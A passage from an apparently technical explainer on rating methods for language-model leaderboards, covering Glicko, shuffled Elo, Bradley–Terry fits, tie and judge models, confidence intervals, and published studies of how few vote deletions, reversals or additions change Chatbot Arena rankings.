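Suppose a newcomer with a rating of 1000 and an RD of 350 beats an established model with a rating of 1000 and an RD of 50. For the newcomer, g is 0.988, E is 0.5 and the new RD is 248. Its effective K is 350, so it gains 175 points. For the established model, g is 0.669, the RD barely changes and the effective K is 9.5, so it loses about 5 points. With a fixed K of 32, each rating would have moved by 16 points. Glicko limits the effect of a newcomer's misleading starting rating on the established model, but the pool's total rating rises by 170 points.

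Each comparison against an evenly matched opponent whose rating is well measured adds 1/(4s²) to 1/RD². After n comparisons, RD² is therefore about 4s²/n and the effective K is 4s/n, the same schedule as before. With a starting RD of 350, the starting rating carries about as much weight as one comparison.

To allow for changes in strength, Glicko adds a constant c² to RD² after each rating period. With one comparison per period, this increase balances the reduction from new results when RD² is about 2sc, which makes the effective K about 2c. A fixed K of 32 therefore suits a competitor whose strength typically changes by about 16 points between comparisons, and K = 4 suits one whose strength changes by about 2. For a frozen model, c should be zero.

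Glicko is an approximate form of the Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Later versions react faster to sudden improvement. Glicko-boost increases a player's rating deviation (RD) after a month of results so good that chance would produce them only 2.5% of the time. It also rates each month twice, the second time using the opponents' updated ratings. In Glickman's worked example, a player who started at 2255 and lost nearly every game is rated 2051 after the first pass and 2075 after the second, because the opponents turned out to be stronger than their old ratings indicated.

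Glicko processes all results within a period together, so their order doesn't matter, although the order of the periods does. A more serious limitation for leaderboards is that Glicko stores no correlations between ratings. If two groups of models are never compared with each other, every rating deviation (RD) still shrinks, even though there is no evidence about the gap between the groups.

### Averaging over many orderings

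Permutation averaging runs online Elo with a fixed K on many random orderings of the same votes, then averages the final ratings. The latest votes count most in a single run, but each vote is equally likely to come late in a random ordering, so all votes have the same average weight, as in a full fit. The gap between two evenly matched models varies from run to run by about √(sK), or 26 points at K = 4, and averaging 1,000 runs reduces that noise to less than a point.

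Averaging over more shuffles doesn't remove two biases. The starting ratings influence every run. With 100 votes on an even pair at K = 4, the starting gap still has 31% of the weight, so if both models start at 1000, a gap that a full fit puts at 35 points averages about 24. The bend in the expected-score curve also widens gaps, by about 8 points for a 200-point gap at K = 32. Permutation averaging is therefore close to a fit when K is small and each model has many times 695/K votes.

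Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, compared Elo ratings averaged over 1,000 shuffles of the votes with a full fit, which they call m-ELO, using 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models. The two methods predicted votes almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.1238 and 0.1234, but they ranked two close models differently. Koala-13B came above Vicuna-7B in the shuffled average and below it in the fit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Koala's many wins over weak opponents, which counted for too much in the shuffled average. Leftover influence from the starting ratings would produce this error if K was small, because the opponent's strength would then hardly affect the points for a win.

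### The Bradley–Terry fit

A Bradley–Terry fit discards the step-by-step update. It is an ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B and 0 everywhere else. There is no intercept. The coefficients θ are the ratings in natural units, and the fit chooses them to maximise

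ln L = sum over votes of [S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E)], where E = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

At the maximum, each model's total expected score equals its total actual score.

Suppose A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and A beats C 7–3. By symmetry, A is as far above B as B is above C. If this gap is x, A's predicted scores against B and C must add up to its 14 wins:

10 × E(x) + 10 × E(2x) = 14

A gap of 100 points gives a win rate of 64% and a gap of 200 gives 76%, which add up to 140%. The fit therefore puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C. It matches every win total but not the result of any single pair. For example, it predicts 6.4 wins for A over B and 7.6 for A over C, when both were 7.

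With more models a computer solves the equations by iteration. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, proposed a simple rule in terms of strengths, a = e^θ:

new a_i = [sum over j of w_ij × a_j/(a_i + a_j)] / [sum over j of w_ji/(a_i + a_j)]

Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j. If all strengths start at 1 and we update A, B and C in turn, the example's two gaps are 70 and 113 points after one round, 104 and 98 after two, and 100 and 100 after three. In Newman's tests with 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, this rule needed 12 rounds on average, compared with 1,270 for the method Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. The starting strengths affect only the number of rounds. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's rule can diverge unless the strengths are updated one at a time.

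### When no fit exists

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the simplest example of a fit that fails. If A beats B five times out of five, the win rate that best fits the results is 100%, which implies an infinite rating gap. A unique, finite fit exists only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A model that never loses or never wins violates this condition, but a single tie, counted as half a win for each side, is enough to fix either case. If the models fall into groups that are never compared with each other, the votes can't determine the gap between the groups, because every possible gap fits the votes equally well.

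The usual repair is a penalty on extreme ratings, which is equivalent to a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing any votes. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the sum of θ² from the log-likelihood. Glickman describes two alternatives that use invented results:

- Pseudo-games give every pair of models δ extra wins in each direction.
- A phantom player has a fixed rating, and each real model gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it.

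Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how likely A should be to win again after a single win. If the answer is 99%, δ is 1/98, and the 5–0 record gives A a lead of 1,076 points. If it is 75%, δ is 0.5 and the lead is 417 points, and if it is two thirds, δ is 1 and the lead is 311. A leads in all three cases, but the prior almost entirely determines the size of the lead. With a record of 50–10, the lead ranges only from 266 points under the strongest of these priors to 279 under the weakest. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, found in simulations that the ranking changed little with the size of a similar penalty.

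Pseudo-games can be a stronger prior than they look, since with 100 models and δ = 0.5, each model gets about 50 invented wins and 50 invented losses. A phantom player's weight does not depend on the number of models. Its pull also levels off for extreme ratings, whereas the pull of a ridge penalty keeps growing. The strength of any of these penalties can be chosen by cross-validation, fitting on part of the votes and checking the predictions on the rest. For predicting how new models will do, Glickman advises holding out every comparison that involves certain models.

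An imaginary opponent rated 1000 serves the same purpose as a starting rating of 1000. A model with no votes is rated 1000, and votes then move it from there. Newman suggests a prior of one win and one loss against an average player. After 20 real verdicts against evenly matched opponents, this prior pulls a rating about 9% of the way back to the average, compared with 89% for online Elo at K = 4. FIDE uses the same method when it adds two imaginary draws against players rated 1800, since two draws count as one win and one loss.

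A prior also produces ratings for a split graph, by centring each group near the phantom's rating. The finished table doesn't show that no vote connects the groups, so whoever runs the fit should check the graph first.

### Anchoring

Without a phantom player or ridge penalty, the votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the zero of the scale has to be set separately. In the three-model example, setting the average to 1000 gives ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, while setting C to 800 gives 1000, 900 and 800.

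The choice matters when the pool changes. If a fourth model joins the example 400 points below B and the average stays at 1000, the other three each gain 100 points without any change in their relative strength. Anchoring to one permanent model prevents this, but the anchor's rating then has no error bar, and every other model's error bar includes the uncertainty in its gap from the anchor. Fang and colleagues cite work recommending a zero average instead because it minimises the variance of the ratings.

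Converting regression coefficients to ratings requires care with the multiplier as well as the zero point. Arena describes its ratings as coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1000. This gives the chess scale if the regression uses powers of 10. If it uses powers of e, the multiplier should be 173.7, and multiplying by 400 would make a 100-point lead correspond to a 56% win rate instead of 64%.

### Models with explicit ties

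Counting a tie as half a win works in a fit as it does in online Elo, and it has the same drawback of implying that equal models tie half the time. Two older models add a parameter ν for how often ties occur. In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), a judge can't tell two competitors apart unless the difference exceeds a threshold. If the strengths are a and b,

P(A wins) = a/(a + νb), P(B wins) = b/(νa + b)

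and the rest of the probability goes to ties. In the Davidson model (1970), a win for A, a win for B and a tie have probabilities in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab). The table sets ν so that equal competitors tie 20% of the time in both models, then shows the results for a 200-point lead.

| Model | Ties between equals | Win | Tie | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 50% | 58% | 37% | 6% | 0.76 |
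| Rao–Kupper, ν = 1.5 | 20% | 68% | 15% | 17% | 0.75 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 18% | 20% | 0.71 |

The same 200 points imply different expected scores, so ratings from different tie models aren't interchangeable.

Szczecinski and Djebbi made an online version by replacing Elo's expected score with one from the Davidson model. Across ten seasons of English Premier League football, its predictions were only slightly better than those from ordinary Elo ratings with a sensible tie probability added afterwards. The gain was largest in seasons with few draws.

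A single tie parameter may be too crude for language models. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted 30 model variants to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. They then let the tie parameter ν vary between pairs, and calculated each pair's value from contributions for its two chatbots so that they didn't need a separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs. This reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude.

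They also let the random variation in performance differ between chatbots and be correlated. This affected the ranking more than the treatment of ties did, although the top chatbots' positions stayed stable throughout. The better tie model is therefore more useful for predicting how often people will prefer one answer outright than for deciding which chatbot comes first.

### A term for each judge

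The full name of Liu and colleagues' method, am-ELO, refers to a second change, which gives each judge k an ability θ_k:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_k(R_A − R_B)))

A judge with a large θ_k nearly always favours the higher-rated model. A judge with a θ_k of zero votes at random, and one with a negative value tends to favour the lower-rated model. The method estimates abilities and ratings together. Reversing all their signs would leave every probability unchanged, so Liu and colleagues require the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most judges vote sensibly. When they dropped this rule, five random starts produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

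On the real votes, the judge term reduced the mean squared error from 0.1234 to 0.1208, a drop smaller than the reported variation of about 0.003. It helped more when the team corrupted up to half the judges, for example by reversing their votes. Inconsistency in the rankings fell to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo, and the method identified the corrupted judges with about 90% accuracy.

Estimating a judge's ability takes many votes from that judge. Liu and colleagues kept only the 42 people with at least 50 votes, which discarded 87% of the original 33,000 votes. The estimate also measures agreement with the overall ranking, not correctness. An expert who notices errors that most voters miss would get a low ability estimate, and am-ELO would give their votes less weight.

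### Confidence intervals

The simplest interval for a fitted rating comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. A sharp peak means that even a small change in the ratings would make the votes much less probable. If x is the row of +1, −1 and 0 for one vote, the curvature matrix is

H = sum over votes of E(1 − E)xxᵀ

and its inverse gives the variances and covariances of the ratings, once an anchor has fixed the zero. For two equal models with n votes, the standard error of the gap is 2s/√n. In the three-model example, the standard error of A's 100-point lead over B is 95 points, so the 95% interval runs from −87 to 287. The ten direct votes alone would give a lead of 147 points with a standard error of 120. The fit does better because A's and B's results against C are also evidence about the gap between A and B.

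This calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and the votes are independent. The "sandwich" interval replaces the assumed variability with the observed variability:

variance = H⁻¹GH⁻¹, where G = sum over votes of (S − E)²xxᵀ

If the model is right, G and H are nearly equal and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. Ties can make them differ. When equal models tie 20% of the time, scores vary less than the win-or-lose formula assumes, and the standard error after 1,000 votes falls from 11 points to 9.8. Repeated votes by the same person raise the true standard error, to about 35 points if 100 people each cast ten identical votes. To account for this, one sums each person's terms (S − E)x before squaring. If the fit uses inverse-probability weighting, both H and G must include the weights. A sandwich interval describes only random error around the best-fitting ratings, so it can't correct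 a bias that would remain with more votes.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. One draws a new set of votes from the record with replacement, refits the ratings, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If votes come in clusters, one should redraw people instead of votes. Small records need a prior in each refit. If a model has nine wins and one loss against a single opponent, 35% of the redrawn sets contain no loss and would give an infinite rating gap without a prior. Glickman adds that if cross-validation chose the strength of the penalty, each refit should repeat that choice. Intervals for ranks need further work, because a model's rank depends on every other rating. Fang and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that gives the votes random weights instead of redrawing them.

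The spread of online Elo across permutations doesn't measure any of this uncertainty, because shuffling reorders the same votes and doesn't account for others the judges might have cast. If A and B have won once each, the two possible orders at K = 4 give leads of only 0.05 points either way, while the standard error of the gap is about 246 points. With 100,000 votes on an even pair, the standard error is about 1 point, but the spread across permutations at K = 4 is still 26 points. Dividing that spread by the square root of the number of shuffles is worse, because more shuffles then shrink the error bar towards zero without any new votes.

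### When online Elo is the better choice

An online score never converges, which Arena describes as both its benefit and its drawback. When the source of the votes changes, the online score adapts, while a batch fit to the whole record averages over old and new conditions. Arena used the online score for RedTeam Arena, which jointly ranks models, players, and the phrases that players try to make the models produce. Human players can improve with practice. Arena used the batch fit for Agent Arena, which ranks models, tools and frameworks.

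Online Elo is also the practical choice when votes arrive in a stream and ratings must update almost immediately, or when an organisation can't keep individual votes, perhaps for privacy reasons. Glicko stores one more number per competitor, which is usually worthwhile, particularly if newcomers arrive often. If a competitor changes at a known time, such as when a hosted model gets a new version, it is better to fit the two versions as separate competitors. If someone suspects an unannounced change and the votes are on file, fitting the periods before and after it separately gives an estimate of the change with a proper confidence interval.

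## Experiments that change the settings, the order or the votes

The formulas for online Elo predict how far ratings move when someone changes K, the starting ratings or the order of the votes. Two teams have tested these predictions on language models, using simulated and real votes. Two other teams kept the ranking method fixed and changed the votes.

### A thousand simulated games

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated games between two models that both started at 1400. They set one model's true chance of winning at 51%, 55% or 60%, with further runs up to 90%. For each setting, they drew one list of 1,000 results and shuffled it up to 10,000 times. Every shuffle contains the same wins and losses, so any difference in the final ratings comes from the order alone. In a second experiment, they varied K from 1 to 64 and compared a single order with the average over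 100 orders.

When the comparisons were run in a single order and the win rate was near 50%, the two models' ratings kept crossing, and the weaker model often finished ahead, especially at high K. The ratings were much steadier at win rates of 60% or more. Averaging over many orders made the ratings consistent with the true win rates, and the averages changed little after about 100 orders.

These results agree with the noise formula, which also shows that the 60% threshold depends on K. A 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead. The noise in a single run is about 37 points at K = 8 and 75 at K = 32, so the weaker model should be ahead at about 3% of stopping points at K = 8 and 17% at K = 32. The 100-order rule also depends on K. Averaging 100 runs divides the noise by ten, which leaves 7.5 points at K = 32, but a 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 7 points. Reducing the noise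 to a third of that lead would take about 1,000 orders.

Shuffling also can't correct an unlucky sample of votes. If A's true win rate against B is 51%, B wins the majority of 1,000 games about a quarter of the time. When that happens, averaging over more orders puts B ahead more reliably. A Bradley–Terry fit would also put B ahead, because the error is in the votes.

### Human votes on Flan and Dolly

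Boubdir and colleagues then used human votes on answers from two open model families, Flan and Dolly. They took 100 prompts from each of four public datasets, which covered dialogue, common-sense questions, sentence writing and reading comprehension. They left out ties.

| Pair | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Flan-t5-xxl against Dolly-v2-12b | 79% to 21% |
| Flan-t5-xxl against Flan-t5-xl | 64% to 36% |
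| Dolly-v2-7b against Dolly-v2-12b | 51% to 49% |

The larger Flan model ranked above the smaller one at every K and with any number of vote orders. The two Dolly models changed places in single runs, and their ranking became stable only with 100 vote orders and a fairly small K. It is still unclear which Dolly model is better. The stable ranking reflects a 51% majority in this sample, and even with a full 400 votes, the 95% interval around that share runs from about 46% to 56%, so another 400 votes could easily reverse the ranking.

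Boubdir and colleagues advise evaluators to average over at least 100 orders, to use a small K for closely matched models and a larger one when there is a clear winner, and not to assume that Elo preserves transitivity. Averaging over orders is sound advice for anyone who has to use online Elo. The advice on K is harder to follow, because evaluators would need to know how close the models are before rating them, and a leaderboard usually contains both close and lopsided pairs. Choosing K from the length of the record, using the noise and decay formulas, is easier, and a full fit doesn't require a K at all.

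### Did transitivity fail?

The warning about transitivity comes from a simulation with three models, in which A plays B and B plays C, but A never plays C. Boubdir and colleagues tried four combinations of win rates, each with K = 1 and K = 16, and with one match order and 100 orders. In two of the four combinations, K = 1 with 100 orders ranked two neighbouring models the wrong way round. In one of these, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time, but C's average rating was higher than B's (1496 for A, 1343 for B and 1361 for C).

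The test was whether A ranks above C when A beats B and B beats C. A ranked above C in all 16 published rankings. The error in this case was that C ranked above B, even though B beat C in their direct matches.

The starting ratings explain the error. At K = 1, an average A–B game moves 0.75 − E(A,B) points from B to A, where E(A,B) is A's expected score. An average B–C game moves 0.51 − E(B,C) points from C to B. With everyone at 1400, both expected scores are 0.5, so B loses 0.25 points per game to A and gains only 0.01 per game from C. After 100 games per pair, B has fallen to 1381 while C is still at 1398. B's expected score against C is now only 0.475, so B gains about 0.035 points per game from C while still losing 0.19 per game to A. C's rating therefore falls long after B's does.

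Repeating this calculation game by game gives the average path of the three ratings:

| Games per pair at K = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1400 | 1400 | 1400 |
| 100 | 1422 | 1381 | 1398 |
| 500 | 1472 | 1350 | 1378 |
| 1,000 | 1500 | 1343 | 1358 |
| 2,000 | 1521 | 1340 | 1339 |
| No limit | 1530 | 1339 | 1332 |
| *Published, K = 1, 100 orders* | 1496 | 1343 | 1361 |
| *Published, K = 16, 100 orders* | 1526 | 1341 | 1333 |

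The row for 1,000 games matches the published K = 1 ratings to within 4 points, including the reversal. The paper uses 1,000 games throughout but does not specify whether this means 1,000 per pair or 1,000 in total. The ratings show that it means 1,000 per pair. With 500 games per pair, A should have reached only 1472, which is 24 points below the published figure. The combination in which both favourites win 75% of their games supports the same conclusion. A's published rating there is 1529, and the calculation gives 1535 after 1,000 games per pair and 1489 after 500.

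C falls below B after about 1,900 games per pair. In this calculation only K multiplied by the number of games matters, so K = 2 with the original 1,000 games would also have been just enough to put C below B. At K = 16 the starting ratings have almost no remaining effect, and the published ratings are within 4 points of their long-run values. Averaging over 100 orders didn't help at K = 1 because every order started from the same rating of 1400.

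By symmetry, the calculation also covers the other reversal, in which A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. It predicts ratings of 1443, 1457 and 1300 for A, B and C, and the published ratings are 1434, 1454 and 1312. The match is looser, probably because of chance in the simulated votes. The K = 16 ratings for the same case put B 166 points above C, which implies a win rate of 72% instead of 75%.

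The experiment is good evidence that a small K with equal starting ratings can misplace models even after 1,000 games per pair. It doesn't test transitivity, because that would require games between A and C. A Bradley–Terry fit has no starting ratings, and with these pairings it would place B above C whenever B won more of the games between them.

The error bars published with these ratings measure only the effect of shuffling the order of the games. At K = 16 they range from 2.7 to 3.3 points, close to the 3.0 that the noise formula predicts for three models and 100 orders. By comparison, the gap between B and C has a standard error of about 11 points when it is estimated from 1,000 fresh games.

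### Four ranking methods on two sets of votes

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared online Elo with a Bradley–Terry fit, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. In the Markov-chain method, a walker moves between models by repeatedly picking a recorded comparison involving the current model and going to the winner with probability 0.8, or to the loser otherwise. The models where the walker spends the most time rank highest.

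The experiments used two sets of votes. The Chatbot Arena set has 244,978 votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. The other set, collected with an evaluation tool called SLAM, has 2,858 votes on 11 models, with between 501 and 529 votes per model.

The team judged each method on transitivity, prediction and sensitivity to settings. To test transitivity, they looked for three models in which the first beat the second in most of their comparisons and the second did the same against the third, then checked whether the ranking kept that order. To test prediction, they fitted each method to 75% of the votes and compared its predicted number of wins for each pair with the actual number in the other 25%. They scored this with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match. If a method predicts 60 wins and the model gets 50, F1 is 2 × 50/(60 + 50), or 0.91. To test sensitivity, they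 measured how much F1 changed across 100 values of each method's setting, such as K for Elo.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo's F1 score varied the most with its setting, K, and was highest at a K below the usual 32. Glicko's F1 score varied much less with its setting. A Bradley–Terry fit without a penalty has no settings to tune.

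Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, unevenly spread sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for small sets or large, evenly spread ones. They advise against Elo in general, although it had the best F1 score on the Arena votes.

The SLAM results give little reason to prefer any method. The four transitivity percentages are consistent with 68, 63, 64 and 62 trios out of 120. In a pool of 11 models, every pair belongs to nine trios, so swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking could account for the whole difference. Each pair also has only about 52 votes, so many of the majorities that define the "right" order must be due to luck. When the votes are evenly spread, even a plain win rate gives nearly the same ranking; its rank correlation with the four methods ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

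On the Arena votes, the fit kept the order of trios clearly better than the other methods, as expected of a method that uses all the votes at once. Its low F1 score is harder to explain. Daynauth and colleagues attribute it to a known problem with rare events in logistic regression, which they think made the fit overrate GPT-4-turbo, but that model's losses were not rare. It won 12,288 comparisons and lost 3,979, or 24%. A fit also matches each model's total score on the votes it uses, so it should come close on a random quarter of the same record. The low score may come from the handling of ties or from a test set that wasn't a random sample. Liu and colleagues, who scored individual votes, found almost no difference in accuracy between a fit and shuffled Elo. The F1 result therefore only weakly supports choosing Glicko over a fit.

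#### Instability after 10,000 orders

Daynauth and colleagues object to Elo mainly because averaging didn't stabilise it. They ran it twice on the SLAM votes with K = 25, averaging over 10,000 random orders each time, and two models changed places between the runs.

By the noise formula, the gap between those two models varies by about 66 points from one vote order to the next at K = 25, so an average over 10,000 orders still varies by about 0.7 points. For two such averages to rank the models differently, the models must have been within a point or two of each other. A fit would rank them the same way every time, but with about 520 votes per model, the sampling error of the gap is roughly 20 points, so these votes can't determine which model is better.

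K = 3 and K = 5 produced different rankings on the SLAM votes, even after 1,000 orderings of the votes. The starting ratings probably contributed, because with this many votes roughly 10% of their effect remains at K = 3 and 2% at K = 5.

### Finding the two votes that change first place

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't use K, but removing a few votes can still change its rankings. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Deleting two votes (0.003%) from a public sample of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough.

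The sample contains about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes, far too many to delete and refit one by one. Instead, the team estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models. In the notation of the Bradley–Terry fit, removing one vote changes the gap between models i and j, in natural units, by about

−(S − E) × cᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the row for that vote, H is the curvature matrix, and c has +1 for model i, −1 for model j and 0 elsewhere. S − E measures how surprising the vote was, and the rest of the formula measures how strongly the comparison bears on the gap. The largest effects come from upsets involving one of the two models.

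The search has four steps:

1. Fit ratings to all the votes.
2. List every pair with one model inside the top k and the other outside, starting with the closest.
3. For each pair, find the votes whose removal would do most to close the gap, adding up their separate effects.
4. Delete those votes, refit and check whether the order has changed.

The procedure takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The refit in the last step confirms every reported change. If the search finds nothing, a small set of votes that would produce a change may still exist, because votes that don't stand out individually can have a large effect together.

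The two votes in the Arena sample were losses by the second-placed model, GPT-4-0125-preview, to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Without those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version ranked first, but only this order fits the votes it lists.) Both prompts were about programming, and GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times.

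Deleting one vote was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top five took three deletions, and changing the top three took 29.

### Worst-case deletion and sampling error

A rough calculation shows how close the two leaders must have been. Suppose a model has 2,000 votes and E(1 − E) averages 0.2, for a total curvature of 400. Removing a loss in a comparison the model had a 90% chance of winning raises its rating by about 0.9 × 173.7/400, or 0.4 points. Removing two such votes can close a gap of only about 0.8 points, while the standard error of the rating is about 9.

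Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random. The same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials when they deleted 1% of the votes (about 575), and in 97 of 100 when they deleted 0.1%. Removing a small random fraction f of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models by √f standard errors, which is a tenth of a standard error for 1%. If every change at the top came from the runner-up overtaking the leader, the 1% trials put the lead at about 0.07 standard errors and the 0.1% trials put it at about 0.06. With a lead that small, the leader has only about a 53% chance of being the better model. Arena's sample did not contain enough evidence to separate first from second, with or without the two upsets.

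Worst-case deletion can also reverse a lead well beyond sampling error. If A beats B by 550 votes to 450, A's lead is 3.2 standard errors from an even split, and reversing it takes 101 deletions, or 10% of the votes. If A wins by 50,500 to 49,500, the lead is again 3.2 standard errors, but reversing it takes only 1% of the votes. This fraction depends only on A's percentage margin, while sampling error shrinks as votes accumulate.

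A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which votes were collected, usually assuming that the votes are independent. The deletion test checks whether removing a few particular votes would change the result. It is most useful alongside an estimate of what share of votes are careless or fraudulent. If that share could plausibly be 1%, a lead that depends on 0.1% of the votes isn't safe, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

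Arena also gives ranks based on confidence intervals, and these are fragile too. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Huang and colleagues changed the set of models tied for first by deleting 29 votes, or 0.05%. This is a weaker result than reversing the order of two models, because the set also changes when another model joins the tie.

#### Why some leaderboards are sturdier

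On MT-Bench, where mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, the smallest deletion the search found that changed first place was 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions made the ranking harder to change. But MT-Bench also has only six models and a larger gap at the top, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better judging from the effect of the larger gap.

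Other results support the explanation based on the size of the gap. When the team removed all of the second-placed model's games from the Arena sample, changing first place took 38 deletions instead of two. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised this to 63. Deleting 17 of 109,892 game results was enough to change the top team in a ranking of the American professional basketball league, even though basketball results don't depend on careless raters. Replacing people with a model judge made no consistent difference, as changing first place then took more deletions on Chatbot Arena but fewer on MT-Bench.

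### Deleting, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to reversing votes, adding votes and removing whole models. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the top competitor.

| Votes | Total | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
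|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Reversing a vote often has twice the effect of deleting it, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. On MT-Bench, 46 reversals have the same effect as 92 deletions.

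The two deletion columns differ by a factor of ten for WebDev Arena, although they should agree because both teams count a tie as half a win for each side. Both searches use approximations to choose the votes, so the true minimum may be lower than either number. A leaderboard that appears robust in one search may not in another.

Changing first place by adding votes is harder. In the most restricted test, the search could choose only which two models to compare, and the higher-rated model always won. Nine added votes still changed first place on Chatbot Arena, because a win over a weaker model raises the winner's rating a little. On MT-Bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, adding up to 5% more votes did not change first place.

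Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-placed model must finish so far ahead that the two confidence intervals don't overlap. At the boundary between ranks 22 and 23 in the Arena votes, two deletions were enough to swap the models, but separating their intervals took 19. Across the seven datasets, the stricter test needed about 13 times as many changes on average, and in some cases the search found no solution within its limit of 5% of the votes.

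The ranking as a whole is much steadier than any one position. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After 30 reversals chosen to disrupt the Arena ranking the most, τ was still about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

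Removing a whole model had a larger effect. The most influential model in the Arena sample took part in 6.2% of the votes. Without it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places, and different models took five of the top ten places. A model's rank can therefore change when a company withdraws a competitor. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, removing a competitor wouldn't change the others' true strengths, and their estimates would change only because there was less information. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of departures from Bradley–Terry.

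### Deliberate manipulation

Outsiders can influence a leaderboard by casting votes. Huang and colleagues cite an attack study by Rui Min and others in which adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. Another study they cite found that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer and vote accordingly. It proposes defences including user authentication, limits on how often one person can vote, and software that detects suspicious voting.

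Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared two ways of moving a chosen model across a rank boundary. Both worked through the same stream of pairs and could accept or discard each one. Choosing votes by their estimated influence took 74 interventions on average, compared with 92 for an earlier method. A leaderboard's operators could use the same influence scores to find and inspect the most influential votes before publishing a change at the top.

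Careless votes distort the rankings less efficiently than an attack because they don't favour any model. If coin flips replace 10% of the votes, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and a 70-point rating gap shrinks to 63. Coin flips spread evenly across the models compress the ratings without changing their expected order, but close models can still swap places by chance, or if the coin flips affect some models more than others. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

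### What simulations and reruns can establish

A simulation has a known correct answer, so it can show when a method ranks models in the wrong order, as K = 1 did with three models. But in Boubdir and colleagues' simulated games, every vote is independent and model A's chance of winning never changes. Real votes are less independent because voters return with the same tastes and ask similar questions, so real ratings are usually less certain than simulated ones.

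Rerunning Elo on real votes can show that a ranking depends on K, on the order of the votes or on two particular votes. It can't show that the ranking is correct, because the correct ranking is unknown. A stable ranking can still be wrong. An alphabetical list of models, for example, would stay the same if votes were shuffled, deleted or reversed.

Reruns can't make up for a shortage of votes either. If two models split their votes 51 to 49, it takes about 9,600 votes for the 95% interval to exclude an even split, and repeatedly reshuffling 1,000 votes doesn't reduce that number. The reruns also kept the pairs the original organisers had chosen to compare, so they can't show what the ratings would have been if the same number of votes had gone to different pairs.

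## Choosing the next pair: design theory and measured savings

Ten models form 45 possible pairs, and fifty form 1,225. The accuracy of the ratings depends partly on how the organisers divide the votes among these pairs.

### Information in one verdict

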